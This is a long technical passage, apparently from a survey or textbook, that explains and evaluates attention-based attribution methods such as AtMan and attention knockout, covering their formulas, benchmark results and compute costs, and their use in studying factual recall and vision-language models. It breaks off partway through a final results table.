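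AtMan computes similarity once, from the embeddings that enter the first layer, and uses the same multipliers in all layers. This suits MAGMA's images because the training objective of its image encoder, CLIP, makes cosine similarity meaningful. A language model's initial word embeddings contain no context, so "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. For text, Deiseroth and colleagues suggest that embeddings from a model such as BERT might work better.

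### The parameter sweep

All of AtMan's experiments, including those on text, use $f=0.9$ and $\kappa=0.7$. These values were chosen by trying combinations on a random sample from OpenImages, a dataset of photographs with outlined objects. Other tasks may have better settings, according to the paper.

In the sweep, masking a token always did worse than the milder correlated suppression. Deiseroth and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a concept is scattered across tokens that have to be suppressed together. However, they describe masking as multiplying a single token's scores by $1-f$. If so, it didn't remove the token completely, and it differed from the other settings mainly in not suppressing similar tokens. The result supports suppressing groups of tokens, but it is weaker evidence that partial suppression is better than complete removal. Testing that would require setting the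 scores of the same group to $-\infty$.

In the sweep, settings also scored higher when their explanations matched outlines drawn by people. If a model recognised a panda partly from the bamboo behind it, a setting that revealed this would score lower. The chosen parameters therefore best recover the labelled object, but they may not best show what the model used.

### Single layers and whole passages

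When Deiseroth and colleagues applied the suppression in only one layer, no layer matched the full method, although layers in the second half of the network seemed to matter more. They propose that suppression needs a "critical mass" of layers because of the residual stream. If "burgers" is suppressed only in layer 10, earlier layers have already copied information from that word to other positions, and later layers can still attend to it directly.

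The method can also suppress a whole passage at once. In one demonstration, the researchers split an employment contract of about 500 tokens into some 50 chunks at full stops, commas and the word "and". They asked which country the contract was based on, with "United States" as the target, and the part that mentioned the laws of Michigan scored highest. The word "United" appears nowhere in the contract, so matching words between the answer and the text would not have found that part. Suppressing chunks helps when several neighbouring words share the evidence, but not when two distant sentences state the same fact, because the model can still use one while the method suppresses the other.

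### When suppression raises a weight

Multiplying by 0.1 moves a score towards zero, which lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. If the three scores are 2, 1 and −3, the third token has a weight of 0.005. Suppressing that token raises its score to −0.3 and its weight to 0.068, almost 14 times as much. Amplifying it with $f=-1$ would lower its score to −6 and its weight to about 0.0002. A score of 0 stays the same for any $f$.

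Because query-key products can have either sign, AtMan's formula means that suppressing a token throughout the network may reduce attention to it in some heads and increase it in others. The token's score combines these effects. A rise in loss could occur because some heads lost the token's information or because others received information they normally ignore.

The problem is more general because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged, so the rows (2, 1, 0), (−1, −2, −3) and (12, 11, 10) all give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. But when AtMan suppresses the first token by multiplying its score, that token's weight becomes 0.25 in the first row, 0.83 in the second and 0.00004 in the third. Heads that behave identically in normal use can therefore respond to the same suppression in opposite ways.

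### Adding a logarithm instead

In an appendix, Deiseroth and colleagues suggest adding the logarithm of a factor to the score instead of multiplying the score, because multiplying it by zero still leaves the token some attention weight. Aleph Alpha's interface uses a factor of 0.1 by default, which corresponds to $1-f$ with $f=0.9$.

Adding $\ln 0.1 = -2.30$ to a score divides its exponential by ten. If the token's original weight is $\alpha$ and the factor is $g$, the new weight is

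$$\alpha' = \frac{g\,\alpha}{1-\alpha+g\,\alpha}$$

The table compares the possible changes for a token with a score of 2 and one with a score of −3. The three equivalent rows all give 0.17 because the result depends only on the original weight. For the same reason, negative scores cause no problems.

| Change to the token's score | Weight of first token in (2, 1, 0) | Weight of third token in (2, 1, −3) |
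|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.005 |
| Multiply by 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.068 |
| Multiply by 0 | 0.21 | 0.090 |
| Add ln 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.0005 |
| Set to $-\infty$ | 0 | 0 |

The additive rule's own weakness is that it has little effect on a head that concentrates on one token. If a token has 99% of the weight, adding $\ln 0.1$ to its score leaves it with 91%. With two tokens at scores of 4.6 and 0, the first also has 99% of the weight, but multiplying its score by 0.1 would cut that to 61%.

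Deiseroth and colleagues found that the additive rule seemed more natural when they chose the factors by hand. On images, it slightly improved precision and recall when they suppressed single tokens but slightly lowered both with correlated suppression. They attribute this difference to the logarithm, which they say distorts the multipliers derived from cosine similarity. Under the multiplicative rule, a token with a similarity of 0.7 to the chosen token loses 70% as large a fraction of its score as the chosen token does. Under the additive rule, its score drops by only 43% as much as the chosen token's (0.99 compared with 2.30), so similar tokens keep more of their influence.

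These differences are small, which suggests that negative scores did not dominate the image results, although the test measured agreement with object outlines and not the effect of suppression inside individual heads. The paper's main experiments use multiplication with correlated suppression. Aleph Alpha's interface defaults to addition and leaves the similarity option off, so its standard settings apply a different method from the one used in those experiments.

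The interface also offers a multiplicative option that uses the lowest score in each row. Its printed formula contains a doubled minus sign, probably a misprint for subtracting that lowest score before multiplying. Subtracting it from the whole row would make every score zero or positive and give equivalent rows the same result. But the lowest-scoring token would then always score 0, so no factor could suppress or amplify it.

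## How accurate is attention suppression, and what does it cost?

AtMan does well when researchers compare its highest-scoring tokens with answers that people have marked in a text. It does much worse when they delete those tokens and measure how much the prediction changes, and on one task its ranking was no better than a random one. It needs little memory but many runs of the model.

### Tests against human annotations

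For text, Deiseroth and colleagues used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. Each answer is a span of the passage, on average 3.4 tokens out of about 153. The model received the passage and the question, and each attribution method scored the tokens with the answer as the target. For images, they used a 6-billion-parameter version of MAGMA and gave it 27,871 photographs from OpenImages, each with the prompt "This is a picture of". The labelled object was the target, and its outline was the correct explanation.

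Let $x_i$ be the score of token $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 inside the marked area and 0 outside it. The two measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i x_i\,y_i}{\sum_i x_i} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i \tilde{x}_i\,y_i}{\sum_i y_i}, \quad \tilde{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\max_j x_j}$$

Precision is the share of the total score that falls inside the marked area. Recall is the average score of the marked tokens divided by the highest score anywhere. If the two tokens of a marked answer score 4 and 1, one other token scores 1 and the rest score 0, precision is 5/6, or 83%, and recall is (1 + 0.25)/2, or 63%. The table gives averages over all samples, in percent.

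| Method | SQuAD precision | OpenImages precision | OpenImages recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 | 15.7 |
| Chefer | 72.7 | 58.3 | 11.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.5 | 60.5 | 10.7 |
| Input × gradient | 51.7 | 59.1 | 10.8 |
| Attention rollout | 23.1 | 43.6 | 1.3 |

The Chefer method weights attention by gradients and by relevance scores that it passes back through the layers. Input × gradient multiplies each input value by the gradient of the output, and integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. On SQuAD, AtMan scored one point higher than Chefer, but Chefer had slightly higher recall.

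Rollout's scores don't depend on the target, so Deiseroth and colleagues adapted it by appending the target to the prompt and tracing attention back from the target. On images, this adapted version gave very large scores to the last two patches, possibly because of the causal mask. They also tried LIME and SHAP, two general-purpose perturbation methods, but abandoned them because they would have needed several hundred thousand runs.

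A useful baseline is a method that gives every token the same score. By the formulas, its precision would equal the marked share of the input. That share is about 2% on SQuAD, so AtMan's 73.7 is a strong result. In OpenImages, the labelled objects cover 56% of the picture on average, so the baseline's precision would be 56. AtMan is 9.5 points above that, the best gradient method is only 4.5 above, and rollout is well below. The baseline would also have a recall of 100, so recall means little without precision. AtMan's recall of 15.7 indicates that the average patch inside an outline scored about a sixth as much as the highest-scoring patch in the picture.

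AtMan also outperformed Chefer on BLIP, a vision-language model with separate networks for the image, the question and the answer. With attention suppressed only in BLIP's image encoder, AtMan had a precision of 64.6 and a recall of 26.4, compared with 59.7 and 20.2 for Chefer. In a preliminary test on 10,000 examples from GQA, whose questions concern relations between objects, AtMan had higher precision than integrated gradients (52.4 against 33.3) but lower recall (24.3 against 27.0).

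### Plausibility and faithfulness

AtMan's precision on OpenImages fell slightly in larger versions of MAGMA, to 64.8 with 13 billion parameters and 63.6 with 30 billion, although the larger models answered questions about images better on two of three benchmarks. Deiseroth and colleagues suggest that more complex models have more complex explanations, which don't necessarily match what people would mark. They may be right, but this test can't confirm it, because an accurate explanation gets a lower score if it includes the background, as with the panda and the bamboo.

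Agreement with human annotations therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, a distinction already raised in the debate over attention weights. The same problem arises with text. If a passage states that Paris is the capital of France and the question asks for the capital, a model may have learned the answer in training and hardly use the passage. A method that highlights "Paris" anyway gets a perfect score, while one that correctly spreads small scores over the question loses precision.

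The researchers chose tasks that mostly require finding a stated fact or naming a visible object, which keeps the gap between the two standards small. They also stress that AtMan shows which inputs change the model's output, whether or not a person would expect them to. Testing that claim requires a measure based on the model's behaviour.

### Deleting tokens in order of importance

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, used perturbation curves for this purpose. An attribution method ranks the tokens, and the researchers then delete them one after another and record the model's output after each deletion. If the ranking is faithful, deleting the highest-ranked tokens first should make the output collapse quickly, and deleting the lowest-ranked first should leave it almost unchanged for a long time. The score is the area between the two curves:

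$$\Delta A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\Big[f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{lowest first}}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{highest first}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the logit of the predicted answer, $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ deletions, and $N$ is the number of points on each curve. Suppose a three-token input starts with a logit of 6. Deleting the highest-ranked tokens first gives logits of 6, 2, 1 and 0, which average 2.25. Deleting the lowest-ranked first gives 6, 5, 4 and 0, which average 3.75. The score is the difference, 1.5. Reversing the ranking would give −1.5, and random rankings score zero on average.

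Using both curves reduces the influence of the replacement value, here an embedding of zeros. If the replacement itself damages the model, it lowers both curves, so part of the damage cancels out.

The text models were two versions of LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters. One predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles, and the other had an added layer that classified IMDB film reviews. The ImageNet results came from an image classifier. The researchers also measured plausibility with Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL on the question-answering dataset SQuAD v2, using only questions that the model answered correctly. Top-1 accuracy is the share of these questions for which the highest-scoring token was inside the marked answer. The figure in brackets is the overlap between the marked answer and all tokens with positive scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

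| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia | ImageNet | SQuAD v2, Mixtral | SQuAD v2, Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 6.19 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 2.60 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 1.54 | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.70 | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 1.31 | 0.05 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.08) |
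| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.08) |

AttnLRP, the paper's own method, propagates relevance from the output to the input in a single backward pass. Gradient-weighted rollout is a later method from Chefer's group.

AtMan does well on question answering. With Mixtral it has the best overlap of any method, because it gives positive scores to few tokens outside the answer. On film reviews, its ranking was no better than random. It scored −0.20 in the paper's main table, which is slightly worse than random, and −0.05 in a more detailed appendix table, which is indistinguishable from random given the standard error of 0.05. On Wikipedia it was clearly better than random but scored less than a third as high as AttnLRP. Poor settings are unlikely to explain the low scores, since Achtibat and colleagues tuned AtMan's suppression factor for each task.

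The two curves for ImageNet, taken separately, show that the ranking failed for the patches it placed highest. With random deletion, the average logit was 4.71. Deleting AtMan's lowest-ranked patches first kept it at 6.27, so the method identified dispensable patches. But deleting its highest-ranked patches first gave 5.57, so this did less damage than random deletion. The tuned similarity threshold was only 0.1, so a patch's score also reflected many patches that barely resembled it.

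New methods tend to rank first in comparisons run by their developers. AtMan came first on most measures in its developers' tests, and AttnLRP came first or equal first on all but one measure here. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports the highest faithfulness for its own method with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual knowledge, SQuAD v2 and IMDB. The size of AtMan's drop between tasks is therefore more informative than its exact rank.

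### Why copied answers suit AtMan

Achtibat and colleagues note that AtMan performs poorly on what they call unstructured tasks, such as classification and next-word prediction. Redundant evidence probably explains much of the difference. When a model copies "1922" from a passage, the information is usually in one place. Suppressing attention to that place might lower the probability of the answer from 90% to 5%, which raises the loss by 2.9 nats.

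The evidence in a negative film review is spread over many words. Suppose ten words each add 0.5 to the logit difference between "negative" and "positive". The total of 5 gives "negative" a probability of 99.3%. Removing one word's contribution lowers the difference to 4.5 and the probability to 98.9%, so the loss rises by only 0.004 nats. The side effects of suppression, such as the shift of attention weight to other tokens, can easily hide a change this small. The experiments also used bfloat16, a number format with less than three significant digits, so rounding may have further distorted small differences.

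Correlated suppression was meant for this problem, but Achtibat and colleagues applied it only to images. It might not have helped much with reviews anyway, because "waste", "dull" and "walked out" can support the same verdict without having similar embeddings.

Next-word prediction lies in between. Predicting a name that appeared only once, a few hundred words earlier, is similar to copying an answer. Predictions based on grammar or topic usually depend on many words at once.

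The deletion test also differs from AtMan in ways that worsen AtMan's result. AtMan weakens attention to one token at a time and leaves the others in place, whereas the perturbation curves erase whole embeddings and accumulate the deletions. A token that matters only after its neighbours have gone will get a low AtMan score, even though the score correctly measures the effect of suppressing that token alone. The poor result on reviews therefore means that single-token effects did not predict what happens when many tokens disappear, which is still a serious failure for someone who wants to know which words a verdict depends on.

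### Time and memory

AtMan uses only forward passes, one unperturbed and one more for each of the $n$ input tokens, so the GPU can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. Gradient methods need only one backward pass, but the GPU has to store every layer's activations until that pass uses them.

Deiseroth and colleagues measured memory use on an Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, using prompts of 128 to 1,024 tokens. AtMan used about as much memory as a plain forward pass. The Chefer method used more than twice as much and ran out of memory on the longer prompts and larger models. Input × gradient used the least memory of the gradient methods they considered for text, but still needed over 50% more than a forward pass.

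The tradeoff is that AtMan takes more time. A prompt of 1,024 tokens needs 1,024 suppressed runs, and each run takes longer as the prompt grows, so doubling the prompt's length at least quadruples the total work. Running several suppressed copies of the prompt in a batch shortens the wait, but each copy needs memory for its activations. In a more realistic test, the researchers scored all 144 patches of an image in a prompt of 165 tokens, with 16 copies per batch and the model split into four pipeline stages. This took one to three seconds, about ten times as long as the Chefer method. With total memory capped at 80 GB, however, the Chefer method could not run on the largest model, with 34 billion parameters.

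The runs are independent, so a company with idle GPUs could do them in parallel and get an answer in under a second, but the total computation would stay the same. Chunking reduces the computation by requiring fewer runs. Scoring the 500-token employment contract in about 50 chunks took about 50 runs instead of 500, but gave a coarser explanation. AtMan also compares better with gradient methods when a user wants explanations for many output tokens, because it can reuse its runs, while a gradient method needs more backward passes.

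Achtibat and colleagues answer the memory argument with gradient checkpointing, in which the GPU stores activations at only some layers and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. The procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, whatever the length of the prompt, and its memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers. A 64-layer model would need to store on the order of 8 layers' activations instead of 64. For a 4,096-token prompt, AtMan would need over 4,000 forward passes for the same prediction.

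Checkpointing narrows AtMan's memory advantage but doesn't remove it. On a machine with four 40 GB A100s, perturbation could handle LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters at its full context of 4,096 tokens, while AttnLRP with checkpointing needed more than the 160 GB available. Both methods need access to the attention weights, so the researchers ran them without FlashAttention, a faster implementation that avoids storing the full matrix of weights.

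Another way to reduce the number of runs per prompt is to do the ablations in advance. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) ablate tokens in a set of training examples and use the effects to learn how much each head's attention weights should count. For a new prompt, the method combines the attention weights accordingly to produce scores. It performed about as well as approaches that use many ablations per prompt, with much less computation. Using the scores to prune less important parts of the context improved the model's answers to questions.

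### Attention interventions on reasoning steps

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a user may want to know which earlier steps led to a later one. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the prompt and the model's output into units, usually sentences or paragraphs. Their main method, AttriCoT, removes each unit in turn and measures the change in the average log-probability of every later unit. A linear regression turns these changes into scores. One run per unit is enough to score its influence on all later units.

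They also tried a method that needs less computation. It sets the attention weights on a unit's tokens to zero in all heads of one layer and rescales the other weights to sum to one. The changed output then passes through that layer's MLP block and goes straight to the unembedding, skipping any later layers. Testing all the units requires only one full run of the model. In a second version, the researchers trained this shortcut to match AttriCoT's measurements on a handful of examples.

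For comparison, the researchers included Thought Anchors, a 2025 method by Bogdan and colleagues that measures how removing a sentence changes the whole distribution over next tokens, and several language models prompted to rank the units. To test each method, they removed up to 20% of the earlier units, highest-ranked first, and plotted the fall in the log-probability of the target unit. A larger area under this perturbation curve is better. In papers that plot what remains of the output instead, a smaller area is better. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for the best version of each method. The first three models in the table learned to reason from outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

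| Method | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen3 8B (distilled) | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT, one run per unit | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Thought Anchors | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Asking a language model | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Attention intervention | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

The attention method reached between 35% and 51% of AttriCoT's area, even though the researchers reported the best of five layers for each model. They dropped it after GSM8K. The other four datasets cover harder mathematics (MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). On these, AttriCoT scored higher than Thought Anchors in every case except Qwen3 8B on ZebraLogic, where Thought Anchors led by 292.4 to 291.7.

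This is weak evidence against AtMan, which suppresses attention in every layer and lets the whole network respond. The shortcut acts in a single layer, an approach that had also worked less well for AtMan. The test also favours AttriCoT because both remove units from the text. Wei and colleagues tested the variant of Thought Anchors that removes text, but a variant that blocks all attention to a sentence throughout the model would have been a closer comparison.

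Any method that scores the prompt directly against the final answer can also miss influence that passes through the model's chain of reasoning. Suppose a problem gives two prices, and the model writes "the total is 12" before it answers. Suppressing one of the prices may barely affect the answer, because the model can read the total from its own text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by tracing influence through the intermediate text back to the prompt. Adding this step to five existing attribution methods improved faithfulness in all 40 tests on two datasets with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, by 11% on average. AtMan could use the same approach, since its runs already give the loss at every position.

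### AtMan in Aleph Alpha's product

PhariaInference, Aleph Alpha's software for running language models, includes AtMan for prompts that contain text or both text and images. Aleph Alpha's *Explainability* gives an example in which "French" contributed most to the completion "cheese". After a small change to the prompt, the completion became "pizza". The words "programmer", "favourite" and "food" supported the new completion, but "French" had the largest effect, in the opposite direction. In an example with a photograph, the word "instrument" and the image tile showing the head of a guitar contributed most.

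Aleph Alpha also recommends using the scores to check for hallucinations, which are plausible statements that a model has made up. The company treats an answer as a hallucination if the supplied context contributed nothing to it, and assumes the answer came from the context if the context contributed a lot. AtMan did best in tests on this kind of task. In a similar test, Deiseroth and colleagues asked how many wheels a bike has, with the employment contract as context, and reported that the irrelevant text did not mislead the method.

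Still, a low score shows at most that the model did not rely on the context. The answer may be correct anyway, as "two" is for the question about the bike. A high score doesn't prove that the model read the passage correctly. AtMan can also miss a fact that the document states twice, so a correct and well-supported answer could look like a hallucination.

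## What does cutting attention between chosen positions show?

AtMan weakens attention to a token from every position and in every layer, so a high score can't show in which layers, or at which later positions, attention to the token mattered. With attention knockout, the researcher chooses some query positions, some key positions and a range of layers, and blocks attention only from those queries to those keys in those layers.

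### One route closed, the others open

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced the method, modelling it on gene knockout, in which biologists disable a gene to find out what it does. If $S^{l,h}_{jk}$ is the attention score from position $j$ to position $k$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, the change is

$$\tilde{S}^{\,l,h}_{jk} = -\infty \quad \text{for } j\in Q,\ k\in K,\ l\in W \text{ and every head } h$$

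$Q$ is the set of chosen query positions, $K$ is the set of chosen key positions, and $W$ is a window of consecutive layers. The blocked links get zero weight, as with the causal mask.

One of the paper's prompts is "Beats Music is owned by", and the answer is "Apple". Suppose each word is one token. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads. Blocking attention from "by" to "Music" in nine layers changes one attention score per head, or 225 scores. Suppressing "Music" with AtMan would change 4,800 scores, because "Music", "is", "owned" and "by" all attend to that position in each of the 1,200 heads.

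As in AtMan's single-layer test, information about "Music" can still reach "by", either in layers before the window or through "owned". If the probability of "Apple" doesn't fall, the model could do without the direct links in the window, but it may still have needed "Music". Geva and colleagues call the transfer in earlier layers leakage, and they block several layers at once to reduce it.

### Factual recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J

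The original experiments used GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 28-layer GPT-J, which AtMan's developers also used. Both models are now old and small, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts that each have a subject ("Beats Music"), a relation ("is owned by") and an answer. Geva and colleagues kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J.

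They blocked attention from the last position to the subject, to the other words, or to itself. Each block covered a window of layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, which they moved through the network one layer at a time. They measured the relative change in the answer's probability, $(\tilde{p}-p)/p$. A fall from $p=0.50$ to $\tilde{p}=0.20$ is a change of −60%, or a contribution score of 0.92 nats in log-probability.

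Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45%. The pattern held whether the subject came first in the prompt or later, although blocking a relation at the start had a larger effect, spread over more layers.

Most of the subject's information came from its last token, the only subject token that can attend to the whole name. GPT-2 XL usually made the same prediction when the last position in the prompt could attend to that token but to no other part of the subject. When it could attend only to an earlier subject token, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50 to 100%.

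Part of the 60% drop comes from blocking the first position of the prompt, which usually hurts these models whatever word is there. This fits the attention sinks described earlier. With the first position left open, blocking the subject lowered the probability by up to 40% instead of 60%. The effect of blocking the relation also shrank, from about 20% to less than 5% in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J. Clear peaks for the subject and the relation remained, but anyone comparing the sizes of knockout effects should check whether the blocked set includes the first token.

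Wider windows also caused larger drops when Geva and colleagues tried widths from 1 to 21 layers. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the relation in a single layer made no significant difference, perhaps because several layers bring in its information. A wide window detects effects spread across several layers but locates them less precisely. If the drop peaks with a nine-layer window centred on layer 30, the important links could be anywhere from layer 26 to layer 34.

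### From blocked links to a mechanism

Knockout can show that important information travels along a link, but not what that information is. To investigate this, Geva and colleagues multiplied internal vectors by the unembedding matrix and listed the tokens with the highest scores. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for the vector at the end of "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "armor". In later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject were words that appear in Wikipedia passages about it.

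Setting the outputs of ten early MLP blocks to zero at that position cut this share by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. The researchers concluded that early MLP blocks add many facts about the subject to its last token before the model combines them with the relation.

They then looked for the layer where the answer reaches the last position. In 68% of the prompts, the answer was the top token in at least one layer's attention output at that position. Blocking attention to the subject lowered this to 30%, and blocking attention to the other words lowered it to 32%. The answer was the top token in MLP outputs in 31% of prompts.

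From these results, Geva and colleagues inferred three steps. Early MLP blocks enrich the subject, the relation reaches the last position, and attention heads then use the relation to pick out the requested fact. The last step is the least certain. The relation does arrive before the subject, as it must if it serves as a query, but it could also raise the answer's probability directly. Reading vectors through the unembedding matrix is also only an approximation, especially in early layers.

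Working mainly with Pythia-2.8B, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up the Facts* that the relation supports the answer directly. On prompts about which sport a person plays, some heads attend to the relation and raise the logits of many sports, whoever the person is. Other heads attend to the subject and raise the logits of facts about it, whatever the question. One such head promotes "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The correct answer gets the highest logit because both kinds of head raise it. On this account, blocking the relation removes support for every sport, so a drop in the answer's probability isn't necessarily due to a failed lookup.

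### What held up in later models

The late arrival of the subject is the best-supported part of the original account. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) reports it in three Llama 3 models and two Mistral models, nearly all of which also depended on the first position. It also appeared in Mamba models, which carry information forward in a recurrent state instead of using standard attention. In Mamba, the relation mattered mostly in later layers, whereas in GPT-2 its influence was strongest in the early layers.

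A fixed window can distort comparisons between models. A nine-layer window covers 19% of GPT-2 XL but 37.5% of the smallest Mamba model. The small models seemed unusually fragile at that width, but with a narrower window they behaved more like the large ones.

The order in which relation and subject information arrive holds less generally. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, tested XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5 in several languages. The subject again mattered most in later layers. But the relation kept mattering until the end in XGLM, and its influence peaked once early and once late in the other two models. In most languages, MLP blocks in XGLM and EuroLLM also produced the answer themselves, although attention still dominated in English.

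A study that did not use knockout gives some support to the original order in a newer model. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) decoded the last position of Llama-3.2-3B layer by layer. At layer 16, the top token was the relation word, such as "religion", in 43% of English prompts and 33% of prompts in other languages. The correct English answer began to appear at about layer 15 and was most common at layer 21, even when the prompt was in another language.

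### Attention or MLP blocks?

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models on the first step of the account, in which MLP blocks enrich the subject. They used 100 facts that the model had completed correctly and perturbed the outputs of whole attention or MLP blocks at the last subject token. One of their tests is also called knockout, but it removes everything a block adds at that position, not a link between two positions.

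Their severing test first adds noise to the subject's embeddings, which makes the answer less likely. Restoring a clean hidden state at the last subject token recovers some of the probability, a procedure called causal tracing. The researchers then repeat the restoration while holding one type of block at its noisy output in the layers where that block type's effect was most concentrated. If restoration normally adds 0.20 to the probability but adds only 0.05 with the MLP output held, severing the MLP block has removed 75% of the effect. The table gives the measured reductions.

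| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, recall depends mostly on MLP blocks in all four models. Cutting attention made practically no difference in the last model, a version of Qwen trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1.

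The other test sets the output of either the attention or the MLP blocks to zero in five consecutive layers, then measures what share of the model's 50 most likely tokens are similar in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing early MLP outputs sharply reduced this share in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. In the two Qwen-based models, removing early attention outputs also reduced it sharply. Choe and colleagues conclude that the Qwen-based models rely more on early attention for recall.

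They attribute the disagreement to how attention works. If one attention layer fails to deliver some information, another may deliver it instead, whereas an MLP block processes each position separately. Suppose that layers 3, 4 and 5 can each bring the same fact to the subject's last token, and later layers need only one copy. Cutting attention in layer 4 alone then changes nothing, but cutting it in all three layers prevents the fact from reaching that token.

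This explanation is plausible, but the tests differ in other ways too. One inserts noisy outputs and measures the probability of the correct answer. The other inserts zeros and measures how many likely words are related to the subject. A model could lose many related words and still answer correctly, or keep them and answer incorrectly. To find out how much rerouting matters, researchers would have to change the number of layers while keeping the replacement and the output measure the same.

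Choe and colleagues consider the zeroing test more reliable for attention because it blocks the output completely. But zeroing five layers may also disrupt processing unrelated to the fact, so a larger effect isn't necessarily a more accurate measurement.

The difference between model families isn't consistent either. Llama-3.2-3B lost many related words when the researchers removed early attention, while Llama-3.1-8B depended more on early MLP blocks. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation of Qwen gave inconsistent results. MLP size, number of heads, attention type and vocabulary size did not explain the pattern. When the researchers restored clean activations with single-token subjects, early attention still had a larger role in the Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL. Its apparent importance therefore doesn't depend only on subjects with several tokens, where the last token has to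 collect information from the others.

### Images have more than one route to the answer

In a vision-language model, image tokens usually come before the text of the question. The final position can attend to the image tokens directly or get visual information through the question tokens, and knockout can block either route.

*Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) blocked attention from text to selected image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Unlike deleting the tokens, this let other image tokens still attend to them, so their information wasn't lost. Even so, performance on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, fell by more than half when the 10% of image tokens that received the most attention from text were blocked. Blocking up to 90% of tokens, starting with those that received the least attention, left performance stable.

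The timing of the knockout matters when a model generates a long answer. The model stores keys and values from earlier positions to avoid recomputing them. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) kept the stored values when it began blocking attention to the image, so text positions processed before that point can still supply visual information.

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) blocked each route in all layers of Qwen3-VL-4B. The table gives the change in accuracy on natural photographs, in percentage points.

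| Task | Final position can't attend to image | Question can't attend to image | Final position can't attend to question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relating two objects | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Locating an object | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Closing the direct route had little effect on any task, but a different experiment indicates that the model does use it to name objects. Salazar and colleagues replaced the hidden states of the question's tokens with those from a run on another image, so that these states and the original image supported different answers. The model gave the answer supported by the original image 97% of the time when naming objects in photographs, but gave the one supported by the replaced states 91% of the time when relating two objects.

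So the model normally names objects using the direct route, but can switch to the text when that route is blocked. Knockout tests whether a route is necessary, so blocking a route the model normally uses will have little effect if the model has a working alternative. The small effects in the last column are harder to interpret, because the model may have switched to the direct route, or the information may have passed through special tokens in the prompt, which the researchers did not block.

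### Counting repairs and new errors

Knockout can also remove a harmful influence, which should improve answers. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models questions about one image while also showing them up to five irrelevant images. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose it in every rotation of the answer options. With five irrelevant images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 70.7% to 51.4%. Telling the model which image to use did not restore its accuracy.

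The researchers then blocked attention in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28. They tested it on questions it could answer without distractors. Before the knockout, it got 2,323 of these wrong when distractors were present and 4,118 right. The researchers used the first group to count the answers a knockout repairs and the second to count those it breaks. The net figures below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

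| Attention blocked | Repaired | Newly broken | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all other positions to distractors | 56% | 5% | +1,100 |
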